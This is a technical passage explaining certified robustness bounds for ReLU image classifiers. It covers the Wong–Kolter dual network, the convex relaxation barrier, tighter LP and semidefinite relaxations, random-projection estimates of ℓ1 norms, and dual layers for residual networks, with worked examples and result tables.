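This restriction does not loosen the bound if the constraints of the earlier layers already imply ℓ ≤ ẑ ≤ u. In that case, some weighted sum of the earlier constraints implies ẑ ≤ u, and it can replace the missing multiplier. Repeating the replacement from the last layer back to the first turns an optimal dual solution into one that the dual network can produce.

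Bounds from Algorithm 1 and from exact linear programs always meet this condition, because each bound follows from the earlier constraints. With either kind, Theorem 1 is correct and the best slopes reach the program's minimum, although finding those slopes may be hard. In the example, the relaxation alone proves only −1 ≤ h ≤ 2. With those bounds, the dual network and the linear program both give z ≤ 2.

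Theorem 1 can fail when tighter bounds come from outside the relaxation, such as from an exact solver or from splitting a neuron into its two phases. Tighter bounds help both methods, but they may help the linear program more. In the example, they lower the dual network's result from 2 to 1.5 and the linear program's from 2 to 1. A verifier could fix this case by capping max(h, 0) at the upper bound on h, but no such shortcut is available for a margin that combines hundreds of neurons.

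### The original tests of tightness

In one of their two tests of the bound, Wong and Kolter solved the linear program for their MNIST architecture and compared its minimum with J. They describe the two values as extremely close on the robustly trained network, and much further apart on a randomly initialised network and a normally trained one. They plot the comparison but give no figures for the gaps. The test measures only how far J falls below the linear program's minimum, so it cannot detect any looseness from the triangle relaxation of the ReLUs.

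Their experiments on HAR, the human-activity data, compare the bound with the one-step FGSM attack. The difference between the attack's error rate and the robust error bound covers all three losses at once, together with any weakness of the attack:

| ε | FGSM error | Robust error bound | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 22.20% | 22.80% | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 36.62% | 37.09% | 0.47 |
| 0.25 | 64.24% | 64.47% | 0.23 |
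| 0.5 | 67.32% | 67.86% | 0.54 |
| 1 | 81.80% | 81.80% | 0 |

The bound is nearly exact here, but the setting was favourable. The network had a single hidden layer, so its activation bounds were exact, and it was trained to minimise this same bound at each ε. The last row adds little evidence, because a network that gives the same answer to every input is easy to bound.

These results left open whether a more exact solution of the program would help on deeper networks, or on networks trained in other ways.

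### The convex relaxation barrier

In 2019, Salman and colleagues identified a limit they call the convex relaxation barrier. It applies to every verifier that replaces each layer's activation functions with a convex region based on activation bounds, including the dual network, Fast-Lin and CROWN. None of these methods can give a tighter bound than the best such relaxation solved exactly, which for ReLU networks is the linear program with triangles.

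Their first theorem proves strong duality, meaning that the best dual bound equals the minimum of the relaxed problem, so working with the dual cannot give a tighter bound. For ReLU networks, this is ordinary linear-programming duality. The theorem extends it to other activation functions, such as the S-shaped tanh, and to cases not covered by Slater's condition, the usual textbook condition for strong duality. Slater's condition requires a point that satisfies the inequalities strictly. No such point exists if, for instance, a neuron's pre-activation is always −1 but its stated bounds are −1 and 1.

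One can also take the dual of the original problem, with the true ReLUs still in place. *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks* proposed this dual and found that it gives no better bound for ReLU networks. Salman and colleagues prove the same for a wide range of activation functions.

Keeping the true ReLU in the dual, instead of relaxing it to a triangle, gives the same bound. In the derivation by conjugate functions, each neuron contributes the minimum of νẑ − ν̂z over its triangle. Because this expression is linear, it reaches its minimum at a corner, and all three corners lie on the ReLU's graph.

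The barrier applies only to relaxations that treat each layer separately. Other convex relaxations can be exact. The convex hull of the adversarial polytope, which is the smallest convex set containing it, is difficult to describe, but it would give the exact worst margin because a linear expression has the same minimum over a set and over its convex hull.

The barrier could still have been harmless in practice, with the linear program close to the truth and only the fast methods far from it. To find out, Salman and colleagues compared three procedures:

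- LP-GREEDY is the Wong–Kolter method, with activation bounds from Algorithm 1 and a final bound from the dual network.
- LP-LAST keeps the activation bounds from Algorithm 1 but solves the final linear program exactly.
- LP-ALL also computes every activation bound by solving linear programs exactly, layer by layer.

LP-ALL reaches the convex relaxation barrier. The improvement from LP-GREEDY to LP-LAST measures how much the choice of slope in the final pass loosens the bound. The further improvement from LP-LAST to LP-ALL comes from better activation bounds. The remaining gap between LP-ALL's bound and the network's true optimum is due to the triangle relaxation of the ReLUs.

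LP-ALL is far too slow for ordinary use. By the paper's estimate, checking ten images on a network with 10,000 neurons requires solving about 100,000 linear programs, which would take one machine eleven days at ten seconds per program. The experiments solved around 100 million linear programs on a cluster of 1,000 machines, using more than 22 CPU-years.

### How much each loss costs on MNIST

In their first experiment, Salman and colleagues measured robust error on the MNIST test set for networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The networks were trained normally, on PGD examples, or with the Wong–Kolter bound. They also ran the exact MILP solver of Tjeng and colleagues with a one-hour limit. Where the solver ran out of time, the table gives a range for the true robust error.

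| Training | ε | PGD error | True robust error (MILP) | LP-ALL bound | LP-GREEDY bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.03 | 20.37% | 20.43–48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| PGD | 0.1 | 15.86% | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| Wong–Kolter | 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |
| Wong–Kolter | 0.2 | 33.85% | 36.33% | 37.50% | 41.67% |
| Wong–Kolter | 0.3 | 57.29% | 59.85% | 60.17% | 66.85% |
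| Wong–Kolter | 0.4 | 81.85% | 83.17% | 83.62% | 87.89% |

For the PGD-trained network, LP-GREEDY overstates the robust error by at least 37 percentage points. Solving every linear program exactly would reduce this excess by fewer than 10 points. The rest, roughly three quarters or more of the excess, comes from the triangle relaxation of the ReLUs. It amounts to at least 27 points, and as many as 45 if the true error is near the lower end of its range.

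The Wong–Kolter network at ε = 0.3 shows the opposite pattern. LP-GREEDY overstates the error by 7.00 percentage points, and solving the linear programs exactly removes all but 0.32 of them, so nearly all the excess comes from the slopes and activation bounds. However, this network already misclassifies 39.22% of the unperturbed images, which limits the practical value of a tight bound, as Salman and colleagues point out. The corresponding network at ε = 0.1 has a clean error of 4.09%, and the triangle relaxation accounts for 2.79 of its 3.87 excess points.

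These figures are counts of images and don't measure how far the bound falls below each margin. A loose bound changes the count only if it is negative when the true margin is positive. The small contribution of the triangles at ε = 0.3 may therefore mean that few images have margins near zero, or that the triangles are tight.

The table has no column for LP-LAST, so it cannot separate the effect of the slopes from that of the activation bounds. Another PGD-trained network in the same experiment has a single hidden layer of 500 neurons, for which Algorithm 1's activation bounds are exact, so the slopes alone account for the gap between LP-GREEDY and LP-ALL. At ε = 0.1, LP-GREEDY gives a bound of 67.50% and LP-ALL gives 60.14%, a difference of 7.36 points. The network's true error is between 14.36% and 30.81%.

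### The gap in the certified radius

The second experiment looked for the largest ε that each procedure could certify, using ten images from MNIST and ten from CIFAR-10. A binary search with PGD gave an upper limit on the distance to the nearest adversarial example. The table shows the averages for a convolutional network with the same layer sizes as Wong and Kolter's MNIST classifier:

| Training | LP-GREEDY | LP-LAST | LP-ALL | PGD |
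|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.0150 | 0.0163 | 0.0189 | 0.0527 |
| PGD, ε = 0.1 | 0.0734 | 0.0771 | 0.0859 | 0.1552 |
| Wong–Kolter, ε = 0.1 | 0.1532 | 0.1608 | 0.1608 | 0.2267 |

For the normally trained network, solving the last program exactly adds 0.0013 to the certified radius, and exact activation bounds add another 0.0026, which still leaves a gap of 0.0338 to the attack. On the PGD-trained network, too, better activation bounds help more than better final slopes.

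The improvements are approximate. To save computation, the search for LP-LAST and LP-ALL stopped at a tolerance of 5% of the LP-GREEDY radius, and several of the reported gains are exactly 5%. The sample is also small, at ten images. Neither limitation could explain a gap of this size between LP-ALL and PGD.

Salman and colleagues summarise the certified radii as 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the PGD radii across all the MNIST networks trained normally or on PGD examples. This range fits LP-ALL, but LP-GREEDY does worse on some networks. Its average radius on one deep convolutional network is about 7 times smaller than PGD's. For networks trained with the Wong–Kolter bound, the PGD radius is mostly less than 1.5 times the certified radius.

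On CIFAR-10, the paper reports a ratio of 1.5 to 2 for all networks. Training with the bound did not consistently narrow the gap there. For a network with the same convolutional design as the one in the table, the median gap between LP-ALL and PGD was 43% of the PGD radius after Wong–Kolter training, 44% after normal training and 25% after PGD training. The Wong–Kolter network still had by far the largest certified radius of the three, because training had moved its adversarial examples much further away.

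PGD gives only an upper limit on the distance to the nearest adversarial example, so part of these gaps could come from attacks that missed a closer one. The MNIST error table suggests that this part is small on small networks, since the PGD error was within 2.6 percentage points of the exact error wherever the MILP solver finished.

### Faster linear programs on graphics cards

In 2026, new methods made good activation bounds faster to compute and reduced the looseness caused by the triangle relaxation. *Batched First-Order Methods for Parallel LP Solving in MIP* (Blin, Gualandi and colleagues, 2026) addresses speed with a solver that handles many linear programs at once on a graphics card. This suits activation bounds, whose linear programs can share the same constraints and differ only in the variable to minimise or maximise.

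The solver repeatedly updates an approximate solution and its multipliers, and the main work in each update is multiplying by the constraint matrix. Stacking the solutions of many programs side by side combines these multiplications into one matrix product, which graphics cards compute efficiently. On one test problem, each product took no longer for a batch of 512 programs than for a batch of 32.

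Blin and colleagues applied it to 20 neural-network verification problems, each with about 1,000 to 1,900 variables. They minimised and maximised every variable in turn, as LP-ALL does for pre-activations. It took an average of 14.8 seconds on a graphics card, compared with 379.7 seconds for Gurobi, a leading commercial solver, solving the programs one after another. The average speed-up was 25.7, which they equate to perfect parallel use of 26 processor cores.

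The method gave a modest gain in tightness, improving an average of 4.1% of the bounds after Gurobi's own preprocessing had already tightened the problems. The numbers in the paper's table match the share of bounds that changed, although its text describes the 4.1% as the average reduction in a variable's range. The experiment did not measure how many more properties could be proved with the new bounds.

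A proof that uses approximate solutions must also account for their error. Blin and colleagues require the multipliers to satisfy the dual constraints to within 10⁻⁸, and they loosen each bound by a safety margin. The dual network needs a margin only for rounding errors, because its multipliers satisfy the constraints by construction.

### Constraints on several neurons

Faster solvers leave the barrier in place, because they solve the same relaxation. A method can get past it by adding inequalities that involve several neurons at once. The two-neuron example shows how much this can help. With a = x_1 + x_2 and b = x_1 − x_2, the two triangles give

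p − ½a ≤ 1 and q − ½b ≤ 1.

Adding them gives p + q ≤ x_1 + 2, and so the bound of 3. But the two left-hand sides are ½|a| and ½|b|, and these cannot both be 1, since |a| + |b| is at most 2. The joint inequality

(p − ½a) + (q − ½b) ≤ 1

is therefore valid, and it lowers the bound on p + q from 3 to the true maximum of 2.

Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, generate inequalities of this form for only a few neurons. Earlier methods did so for all neurons, which takes much more computation. Shmuel and Katz adapt a rule that verifiers use to choose which neuron to split, and use it to pick two or three neurons from one layer whose relaxations seem to weaken the output bound most. Each inequality adds or subtracts the terms of at least two of these neurons. Two neurons allow four combinations of signs, and three allow twenty, including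 those that leave one neuron out.

It remains to find the smallest valid right-hand side, which Shmuel and Katz compute by improving a dual bound with gradient steps. They include the joint inequalities found earlier in this dual as further constraints with their own multipliers, so each inequality can help tighten the next. To improve the result, they also split the selected neurons into their phases, bound each combination of phases separately and keep the weakest bound. In the example, the left-hand side equals x_1, −x_1, x_2 or −x_2 in the four cases, so the weakest bound is 1.

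They added the method to Marabou, a verifier that searches over the phases of neurons, and used it once before the search. Within a limit of just under four hours per problem, the new version solved 301 of 344 robustness problems on MNIST networks, while the ordinary version, which starts with DeepPoly bounds, solved 202. A third version generated joint inequalities for nearly all neurons and solved only 94, because it spent too long on them. On one network with eight layers of 100 neurons, the selective method raised the number of solved problems from 33 to 98 out of 100.

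None of the test networks used only ReLUs. Most of the problems involved leaky ReLUs, and others included functions such as the sigmoid or the maximum of several neurons. The results show that a few joint inequalities can be worth the extra computation, but not how much they would help on the ReLU classifiers that Salman and colleagues studied.

### Relaxations with products of neurons

Another way past the barrier is to use constraints that are not linear. A ReLU satisfies

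z ≥ 0, z ≥ ẑ and z(z − ẑ) = 0,

and these conditions describe it exactly. A semidefinite relaxation keeps the last condition by introducing a new variable for each product of two quantities in the network. It then requires the matrix of these variables to have no negative eigenvalues, a property that every matrix of real products has.

For the two-neuron example, let s = p + q and d = p − q. The product rules are p² = pa and q² = qb. Adding them and rearranging gives

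(s − x_1)² + (d − x_2)² = x_1² + x_2² ≤ 2.

So s is at most x_1 + √2, which is about 2.41 in the worst case. The semidefinite relaxation gives this value when it limits the inputs by x_1² ≤ 1 and x_2² ≤ 1. This bound is tighter than the 3 from the triangles but still above the true maximum of 2.

A stronger version, called a doubly non-negative relaxation, also requires the product of any two non-negative quantities to be non-negative. In the example, p − a and q − b are never negative, yet their product is about −0.21 in every solution that reaches 2.41. The requirement excludes these solutions and lowers the bound further.

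Zhang, Papalia and colleagues (2026) developed a faster way to solve them in *(DNN)²*. Across 100 ReLU networks, their bound matched the exact MILP answer in 95% of cases, while the standard semidefinite relaxation often left a significant gap. *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* uses second-order cone constraints, which lie between linear and semidefinite ones.

Computation is the main obstacle, since the number of products grows with the square of the number of neurons. Zhang and colleagues avoid storing the full matrix by writing it as YYᵀ, where Y has only two columns. In their tests, the solution time grew about linearly with network size, whereas a standard solver's time grew cubically.

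The factored problem is no longer convex, so a solver may stop at a local minimum above the global minimum, and that value is not a valid lower bound. Zhang and colleagues therefore need to prove separately that the solution is globally optimal, which requires multipliers for which a certain matrix has no negative eigenvalues. Many sets of multipliers can fit the same solution, and the solver may return one that fails this test even when the solution is optimal. Their procedure searches the possible sets for one that passes. Until it finds one, the computed value is not a guaranteed bound, whereas every pass of the dual network gives a valid bound.

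## Estimating the expensive terms with random projections

Joint inequalities and semidefinite relaxations tighten the bound but require more computation for each image. Training needs a bound that is faster to compute, because it computes the bound for every image in every epoch. To reduce this work, Wong and colleagues used random projections, as Wong and Kolter had suggested, to estimate the two terms of J that are slow to compute. These estimates, used during training, need a fixed number of passes per layer however wide the network is.

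### The two terms that need every row

Most of J takes little work. For the bounds of layer i+1, the input term is the product

xᵀν̂_1 = xᵀ W_1ᵀ D_2 W_2ᵀ ⋯ D_i W_iᵀ.

If we multiply from the left, xᵀW_1ᵀ is a single vector, and so is the result of every further multiplication. One pass therefore gives this term for all neurons of the layer, and the same is true of each bias vector.

This shortcut doesn't work for the terms ε‖ν̂_1‖₁ and Σ ℓ[ν]₊. A pass that starts with a vector of ones gives the sum of the entries in each column of ν̂_1, but the norm is the sum of their absolute values. For a column with entries 2 and −1, the pass gives 1, while the norm is 3. Algorithm 1 therefore needs a separate pass for every input and every unstable neuron.

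One could compute a random sample of the rows and scale up the result. Li, Hastie and Church, in *Nonlinear Estimators and Tail Bounds for Dimension Reduction in l₁*, point out that sampling has no performance guarantee and that large datasets are often sparse. Robust training also tends to produce sparse weights. If only one of 784 entries were non-zero, a sample of 50 rows would miss it 94% of the time. Random projection avoids this because every sample is a weighted sum of all the rows.

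### Cauchy random variables

The weights in these sums come from the Cauchy distribution. A standard Cauchy number is the tangent of an angle drawn uniformly between −90° and 90°. Half of the angles lie within 45° of zero, so half of the numbers lie between −1 and 1. Angles near −90° or 90° give numbers that are very large in absolute value, and about one draw in 16 is larger than 10 in absolute value. The density at v is 1/(π(1 + v²)). Multiplying a standard Cauchy number by γ > 0 gives a Cauchy number with scale γ.

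Let v_1, …, v_n be independent standard Cauchy numbers and w_1, …, w_n fixed weights. The sum

w_1v_1 + … + w_nv_n

is again a Cauchy number, and its scale is |w_1| + … + |w_n|, the ℓ1 norm of the weights. The proof uses the characteristic function, the expected value of exp(itv), which determines a distribution completely. For a standard Cauchy number it is exp(−|t|). The characteristic function of a sum of independent terms is the product of theirs, so here it is

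exp(−|w_1t|) · … · exp(−|w_nt|) = exp(−‖w‖₁|t|),

which belongs to a Cauchy number with scale ‖w‖₁. With normally distributed numbers, the same argument gives the sum of the squared weights, and so the ℓ2 norm.

Finding the norm has now become a statistical problem, which is to estimate the scale of a Cauchy distribution from samples. Half of the samples lie within one scale of zero, so the median of their absolute values estimates the scale. With r independent random vectors v⁽¹⁾, …, v⁽ʳ⁾, the estimate is

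‖w‖₁ ≈ median( |wᵀv⁽¹⁾|, …, |wᵀv⁽ʳ⁾| ).

Li and colleagues credit this estimator to work by Indyk in 2000.

Averaging the absolute values would not work, because the expected absolute value of a Cauchy number is infinite. Rare huge values contribute so much that the average grows without limit as the sample grows. Averaging the signed sums doesn't help either. By the rule above with all weights equal to 1/r, the average of r standard Cauchy numbers is itself a standard Cauchy number, so it is spread as widely around zero as a single draw.

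### Passing random vectors through the network

A variant of the two-neuron example shows the procedure. The hidden neurons still have the pre-activations x_1 + x_2 and x_1 − x_2, with both inputs between −1 and 1, but the output is now

max(x_1 + x_2, 0) + 3·max(x_1 − x_2, 0).

Both neurons have bounds −2 and 2 and a fixed slope of ½. The exact method gives ν̂_1 = (2, −1), whose ℓ1 norm is 3.

To estimate this norm, we treat a vector of two Cauchy numbers as if it were an input. It passes forward through the first weight matrix, the factors ½ and the second weight matrix, without biases or ReLUs. Five such vectors might give:

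| Random vector | After the first matrix | After the factors ½ | Output | Absolute value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, −1.9) | (−1.5, 2.3) | (−0.75, 1.15) | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| (−0.6, 0.3) | (−0.3, −0.9) | (−0.15, −0.45) | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| (1.7, −0.8) | (0.9, 2.5) | (0.45, 1.25) | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| (−0.2, 14.1) | (13.9, −14.3) | (6.95, −7.15) | −14.5 | 14.5 |
| (0.9, 0.5) | (1.4, 0.4) | (0.7, 0.2) | 1.3 | 1.3 |

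Each output equals twice the first random number minus the second, although the calculation never forms ν̂_1. The median of the absolute values is 2.7, close to the true norm of 3. Their average is 4.84, mostly because of the single draw of 14.1. Five samples are too few for a reliable estimate, and another five could easily give a median of 2 or 5.

With two inputs this saves no computation, since two basis vectors would give the exact answer. But the number of random vectors doesn't have to grow with the number of inputs. Each pass also produces one sample for every neuron in the next layer, so the same r passes estimate the norms for the whole layer, even if it has thousands of neurons.

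### The penalty for unstable neurons

The second costly term contains positive parts, which Wong and colleagues rewrite with the identity

[a]₊ = (|a| + a)/2.

Since ℓ is negative at every unstable neuron, ℓ|ν| = −|ℓν|, and the penalty for one layer becomes

Σ ℓ[ν]₊ = ½( −Σ |ℓν| + Σ ℓν ),

with all sums over the unstable neurons. The last sum has no absolute values, so a single vector is enough to compute it. The sum of |ℓν| is an ℓ1 norm, and Cauchy vectors can estimate it.

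Let d be the vector with entry ℓ at each unstable neuron of the layer and zero elsewhere. One pass starts with d and gives Σ ℓν. Another r passes start with Cauchy vectors multiplied entrywise by d, and the median of their absolute outputs estimates Σ |ℓν|. In the example, ν_2 = (0.5, 1.5) and d = (−2, −2), so the two sums are −4 and 4. The penalty is ½(−4 − 4) = −4, which raises the upper bound to 3 + 4 = 7. The lower bound uses the same passes with the sign of ν changed, so its penalty is ½(−4 + 4) = 0.

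Wong and colleagues derive this version in their appendix. The formula in the main text defines d incorrectly, setting it to zero at the unstable neurons and u/(u − ℓ) at the others. In the example, that would make both d and the penalty zero.

For the MNIST classifier with three hidden layers, 50 projections take 50 passes from the input and 51 from each hidden layer, or 203 in total. The exact method takes up to 5,588.

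### Why the slope has to be fixed

The random vectors pass from the input towards the output, in the opposite direction to the dual network. This works only because the fixed slope makes the dual network a product of matrices, which can be multiplied starting from either end. A random vector can therefore pass through W_1ᵀ and D_2 before anything is known about the later layers.

With any other slope, the factors depend on the signs of ν̂, so propagating a random vector from the first layer would require a different set of factors for each neuron in the later layers.

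CROWN's adaptive slopes and the optimised slopes of α-CROWN therefore both rule out these projections.

### How accurate the median is

For large r, the relative error of the median has a standard deviation of about π/(2√r), according to Li and colleagues' formula. This is 22% for 50 projections and 11% for 200. For 10 projections it is roughly 50%, although the formula is less reliable for so few.

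The median is also too high on average. Li and colleagues call this bias severe for 20 projections or fewer and negligible beyond 50. Their correction formula gives a bias of more than 10% for 11 projections and about 2.5% for 51. The bias comes from the distribution's long upper tail, since an estimate can be far above the true norm but never below zero.

Wong and colleagues measured the errors on a random and a robustly trained convolutional layer, with 10, 50 and 100 projections. The estimates were roughly normally distributed around the true value in both layers and became more precise with more projections. They found no cases where the estimate failed.

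Such errors matter less in training than they would in a proof. Gradient descent already works with noisy gradients, because each step uses only a small batch of images. For a column of ν̂_1, the exact gradient of the norm is the vector of signs, (1, −1) in the example. The gradient of the estimate is (0.4, −1.9), the random vector that produced the median. It has the right signs but the wrong sizes. Over many draws, the estimate averages to a fixed multiple of the true norm, so its gradient for a given column averages to the same multiple of the true gradient.

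The median also saves memory. Computing gradients normally requires storing the intermediate results of every pass. But the median depends only on the middle sample, so software only has to backpropagate through the selected entries.

### Estimates are not certificates

With an odd number of projections, the median is below the true norm exactly half the time, and each underestimate makes an interval too narrow. In the first hidden layer, the exact bounds have no slack, so any narrower interval is invalid. For example, the neuron with pre-activation x_1 + x_2 has norm 2 and can take any value from −2 to 2, so an estimate of 1.8 would exclude values that real inputs produce.

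The error can also make a neuron look always active when it isn't. If that neuron had a bias of 1.9, its true range would be −0.1 to 3.9, but the estimated range would be 0.1 to 3.7. The neuron would then be treated as always active, without the triangle relaxation it needs, and the bounds for later layers would be computed from a false assumption. A robust loss computed this way is approximate and may be lower than the worst loss an attacker can cause.

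None of this affects a certificate computed afterwards with the exact bound, because Algorithm 1 gives a valid bound for any weights, however they were trained. Wong and colleagues note that the exact computation is easier at test time because gradients no longer have to be stored. The software can pass the rows through the network in small groups and add up their absolute values as it goes. This limits memory use, but the running time still grows quadratically.

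### A certificate that holds with high probability

For networks where even one exact computation takes too long, Wong and colleagues describe a certificate that may fail with a small probability δ. It requires estimates that are very likely to be at least as large as the true norms, so the median is unsuitable.

They use the geometric mean of the r absolute values instead:

G = ( |wᵀv⁽¹⁾| · … · |wᵀv⁽ʳ⁾| )^(1/r).

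The logarithm of the geometric mean is the average of the logarithms of the samples. Taking logarithms shrinks the huge values, and Li and colleagues show that the logarithm of each sample has mean log‖w‖₁ and finite variance π²/4, so the average converges to log‖w‖₁. They find the geometric mean, after a small correction for bias, more accurate than the median for small r. They also derive explicit bounds on the probability of a large error, which are difficult to obtain for the median.

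To be on the safe side, divide G by 1 − η, where η is a safety margin between 0 and 1. The probability that the result still falls below the true norm is at most

exp( −r·[ y·arctan(y) − ½·log(1 + y²) ] ), with y = (2/π)·log(1/(1 − η)).

A larger margin or more projections make a failure less likely.

One certificate depends on many such numbers, and all of them have to be large enough. A neuron in the first hidden layer needs one estimate, for its input norm. A neuron in the second needs two, because it also has a penalty from the first, and a neuron in the third needs three. The MNIST classifier has 3,136, 1,568 and 100 neurons in its hidden layers, so the total is

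N = 3,136 + 2·1,568 + 3·100 = 6,572.

The probability that at least one estimate fails is at most the sum of the individual failure probabilities (the union bound). If each of the N estimates fails with probability at most δ/N, the whole certificate fails with probability at most δ. For δ = 0.01, each estimate can then fail with probability at most about 1.5 in a million.

Wong and colleagues reach this level by computing each estimate m times with independent random vectors and keeping the largest result. The largest is too low only if all m are, so each one can have a failure probability of up to (δ/N)^(1/m). For m = 10 this limit is 0.26, and they meet it with 200 projections and η = 0.22. The formula gives a failure probability of about 0.08 for these values, so roughly 110 projections would have been enough.

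This certificate has little use on MNIST. Ten repeats with 200 projections take 2,000 random vectors from the input alone, while the exact method needs 784. The bound is also looser, because dividing by 0.78 adds 28% to the estimated norm and keeping the largest of ten results adds more. The estimate is typically about one and a half times the true norm, and the intervals widen accordingly at every layer. Random projections would help only on a network with far more inputs or unstable neurons.

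The probability formula also assumes that the random vectors are independent of the matrices they pass through. Training violates this assumption because it reuses the same vectors from layer to layer, and the factors in D_i depend on bounds that those vectors helped to estimate. A strict certificate would require new vectors for each layer's bounds, and therefore more passes.

### Time, memory and accuracy

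Wong and colleagues timed both methods on a single convolutional layer with 3 × 3 filters, using MNIST-sized images and adding filters to increase the number of hidden neurons. On one graphics card, the exact method ran out of memory at about 50,000 neurons (50,280 in the paper's text, 52,800 in a caption). With random projections, the time grew linearly, by 2.26 × 10⁻⁷ seconds per neuron, and reached 0.96 seconds at 4,202,240 neurons. Because the test used only one layer, it doesn't measure the effect of depth.

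They also trained complete networks on MNIST, a dataset small enough for exact training. With ten projections, the classifier with 4,804 ReLUs reached a test error comparable to that of exact training. One pass through the data took less than a minute and used under 700 MB of memory. In Wong and Kolter's original experiments, which used a different graphics card, the same architecture needed gigabytes of memory and about three minutes per pass.

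The error curves suggest that training with random projections also narrows the gap between the robust error on the training images and on the test images. Wong and colleagues attribute this to the higher variance of the bounds estimated during training. A higher training error therefore need not mean a correspondingly higher test error.

The paper describes the projections as causing "no degradation in performance from the previous work". This is true relative to the earlier robust error bound of 5.82% at ε = 0.1, since the same architecture reached 4.99% with 50 projections. But exact training under the new set-up reached 4.48%, so the improvement over 5.82% came from other changes to the training, including starting ε at 0.01 instead of 0.05 and repeatedly halving the learning rate. Compared with exact training, the projections left 51 more of the 10,000 test images without a certificate,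 and the clean error rose from 1.26% to 1.37%. Each figure comes from a single reported result, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

### Perturbations limited in Euclidean length

If the attacker's change is bounded in ℓ2 norm, the input term of J contains ‖ν̂_1‖₂ instead of ‖ν̂_1‖₁, and normally distributed random vectors can replace the Cauchy vectors for this term. Each output is then normally distributed with variance ‖ν̂_1‖₂², so the average of the squared outputs estimates the squared norm. Averaging works here because the squares have a finite mean and variance. With 50 projections, the relative error in the norm has a standard deviation of about 10%, less than half that of the median estimate from Cauchy vectors.

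The change affects only the input term. The penalty Σ ℓ[ν]₊ comes from the hidden neurons and contains absolute values whatever the shape of the ball, so estimating it still requires Cauchy vectors.

Wong and colleagues tested ℓ2 perturbations on MNIST with a radius of 1.58, chosen so that the ball has about the same volume as the ℓ∞ ball with ε = 0.1. This radius is large, roughly half the smallest distance between any two digits in the dataset. The small network had a robust error bound of 56.48% after exact training and 56.32% after training with projections. Its clean error was 11.86% after exact training and higher, at 13.11%, after training with projections.

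## Residual networks, cascades and the results of 2018

Random projections made it feasible to train larger networks, but the dual network still covered only networks in which each layer takes its input only from the one before. Residual networks (ResNets), a common design for image classifiers, have skip connections that carry the output of one layer past the next few and add it to a later result. Wong and colleagues therefore rederived the bound in a modular form, in which each operation has its own dual and software assembles the dual of the whole network from these.

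### A bound for any architecture

The modular version counts every operation as a layer, so a matrix multiplication and the ReLU after it are two layers. Each layer may use the outputs of all earlier ones:

z_i = Σ_{j<i} f_ij(z_j), for i = 2, …, k,

where z_1 is the input, z_k is the vector of class scores, and most of the functions f_ij are absent in practice.

Now give each layer a vector ν_i, with ν_k = −c as before. For any choice of the other vectors, the margin equals

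cᵀz_k = −ν_1ᵀz_1 + Σ_{i=1}^{k−1} [ ν_iᵀz_i − Σ_{j>i} ν_jᵀf_ji(z_i) ].

This follows from collecting the terms f_ji(z_i) that belong to the same layer j. They add up to z_j, and then everything cancels except −ν_kᵀz_k.

Each bracket contains the values of only one layer, so we can minimise the brackets one at a time. This gives a lower bound, because the layers no longer have to agree with one another. The minimum of bracket i is −χ_i*, where

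χ_i* = max over z_i of [ −ν_iᵀz_i + Σ_{j>i} ν_jᵀf_ji(z_i) ].

This is a conjugate function, like the one used earlier for a single neuron. The underlying function is 0 if the later values are those that the network's operations produce from z_i, and infinite otherwise. Grouping the constraints by the layer they start from, instead of the layer they lead to, makes skip connections manageable because it keeps constraints that share the same input z_i in the same bracket.

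The maximum may be hard to compute, but any upper bound h_i on it will do. The general bound is

J = −xᵀν_1 − ε‖ν_1‖_* − Σ_{i=1}^{k−1} h_i,

where ‖·‖_* is the dual norm. Wong and colleagues use the term "dual layer" for a rule that computes ν_i from the later vectors, together with a bound h_i that holds whenever ν_i follows the rule. J is valid for any combination of dual layers, and its tightness depends on how close each h_i is to χ_i*.

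### Dual layers for linear maps and ReLUs

For a linear map z_{i+1} = W_i z_i + b_i, the expression to maximise is

(W_iᵀν_{i+1} − ν_i)ᵀz_i + ν_{i+1}ᵀb_i.

The expression has no upper limit unless its first factor is zero, which requires ν_i = W_iᵀν_{i+1}. The remaining term is h_i = ν_{i+1}ᵀb_i, and this dual layer is exact.

For a ReLU, the rule is ν_i = D_iν_{i+1}, with the same diagonal matrix D_i as in the original dual network. The bound is

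h_i = −Σ_{j unstable} ℓ_{i,j}[ν_{i,j}]₊.

All the looseness in the bound comes from the ReLU dual layer, which relies on the triangle relaxation. Alternating this layer with the linear dual layer reproduces the original dual network, including its bias terms and its penalties for unstable neurons.

### Skip connections run backwards

Suppose that the input z_1 of a residual block passes through a linear map, a ReLU and another linear map, and that the block then adds z_1 to the result:

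z_2 = W_1z_1 + b_1, z_3 = max(z_2, 0), z_4 = W_3z_3 + b_3 + z_1.

Since z_1 now appears in two places, the expression for its layer has an extra term ν_4ᵀz_1. It stays finite only if

ν_1 = W_1ᵀν_2 + ν_4.

The vector ν_4 therefore reaches ν_1 by two routes. One passes backwards through W_3ᵀ, the ReLU's dual layer and W_1ᵀ, and the other goes straight from ν_4 to ν_1. The dual has the same skip connection as the network, running in the opposite direction. The connection itself adds nothing to h and causes no looseness. (The formula in the paper's appendix has the wrong index on the skip term and on the bias term.)

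A block with one input t between −1 and 1 shows why the two routes have to be combined. Let W_1 = −1 and W_3 = 1, with no biases. The output is max(−t, 0) + t = max(t, 0), which lies between 0 and 1. The ReLU's input has bounds −1 and 1, which give a slope of ½.

| Step | c = 1 | c = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| ν_4 = −c | −1 | 1 |
| ν_3 = W_3ᵀν_4 | −1 | 1 |
| ν_2, after the ReLU's dual layer | −½ | ½ |
| ν_1 = W_1ᵀν_2 + ν_4 | ½ − 1 = −½ | −½ + 1 = ½ |
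| −ε‖ν_1‖₁ | −½ | −½ |
| Penalty ℓ[ν_2]₊ | 0 | −½ |
| J | −½ | −1 |

So the dual network bounds the output between −½ and 1. Bounding the two routes separately would give 0 to 1 for the ReLU and −1 to 1 for the skip connection, so −1 to 2 for their sum. The dual network gives tighter bounds because it adds the two effects of t, which partly cancel, before taking an absolute value.

### Assembling the dual automatically

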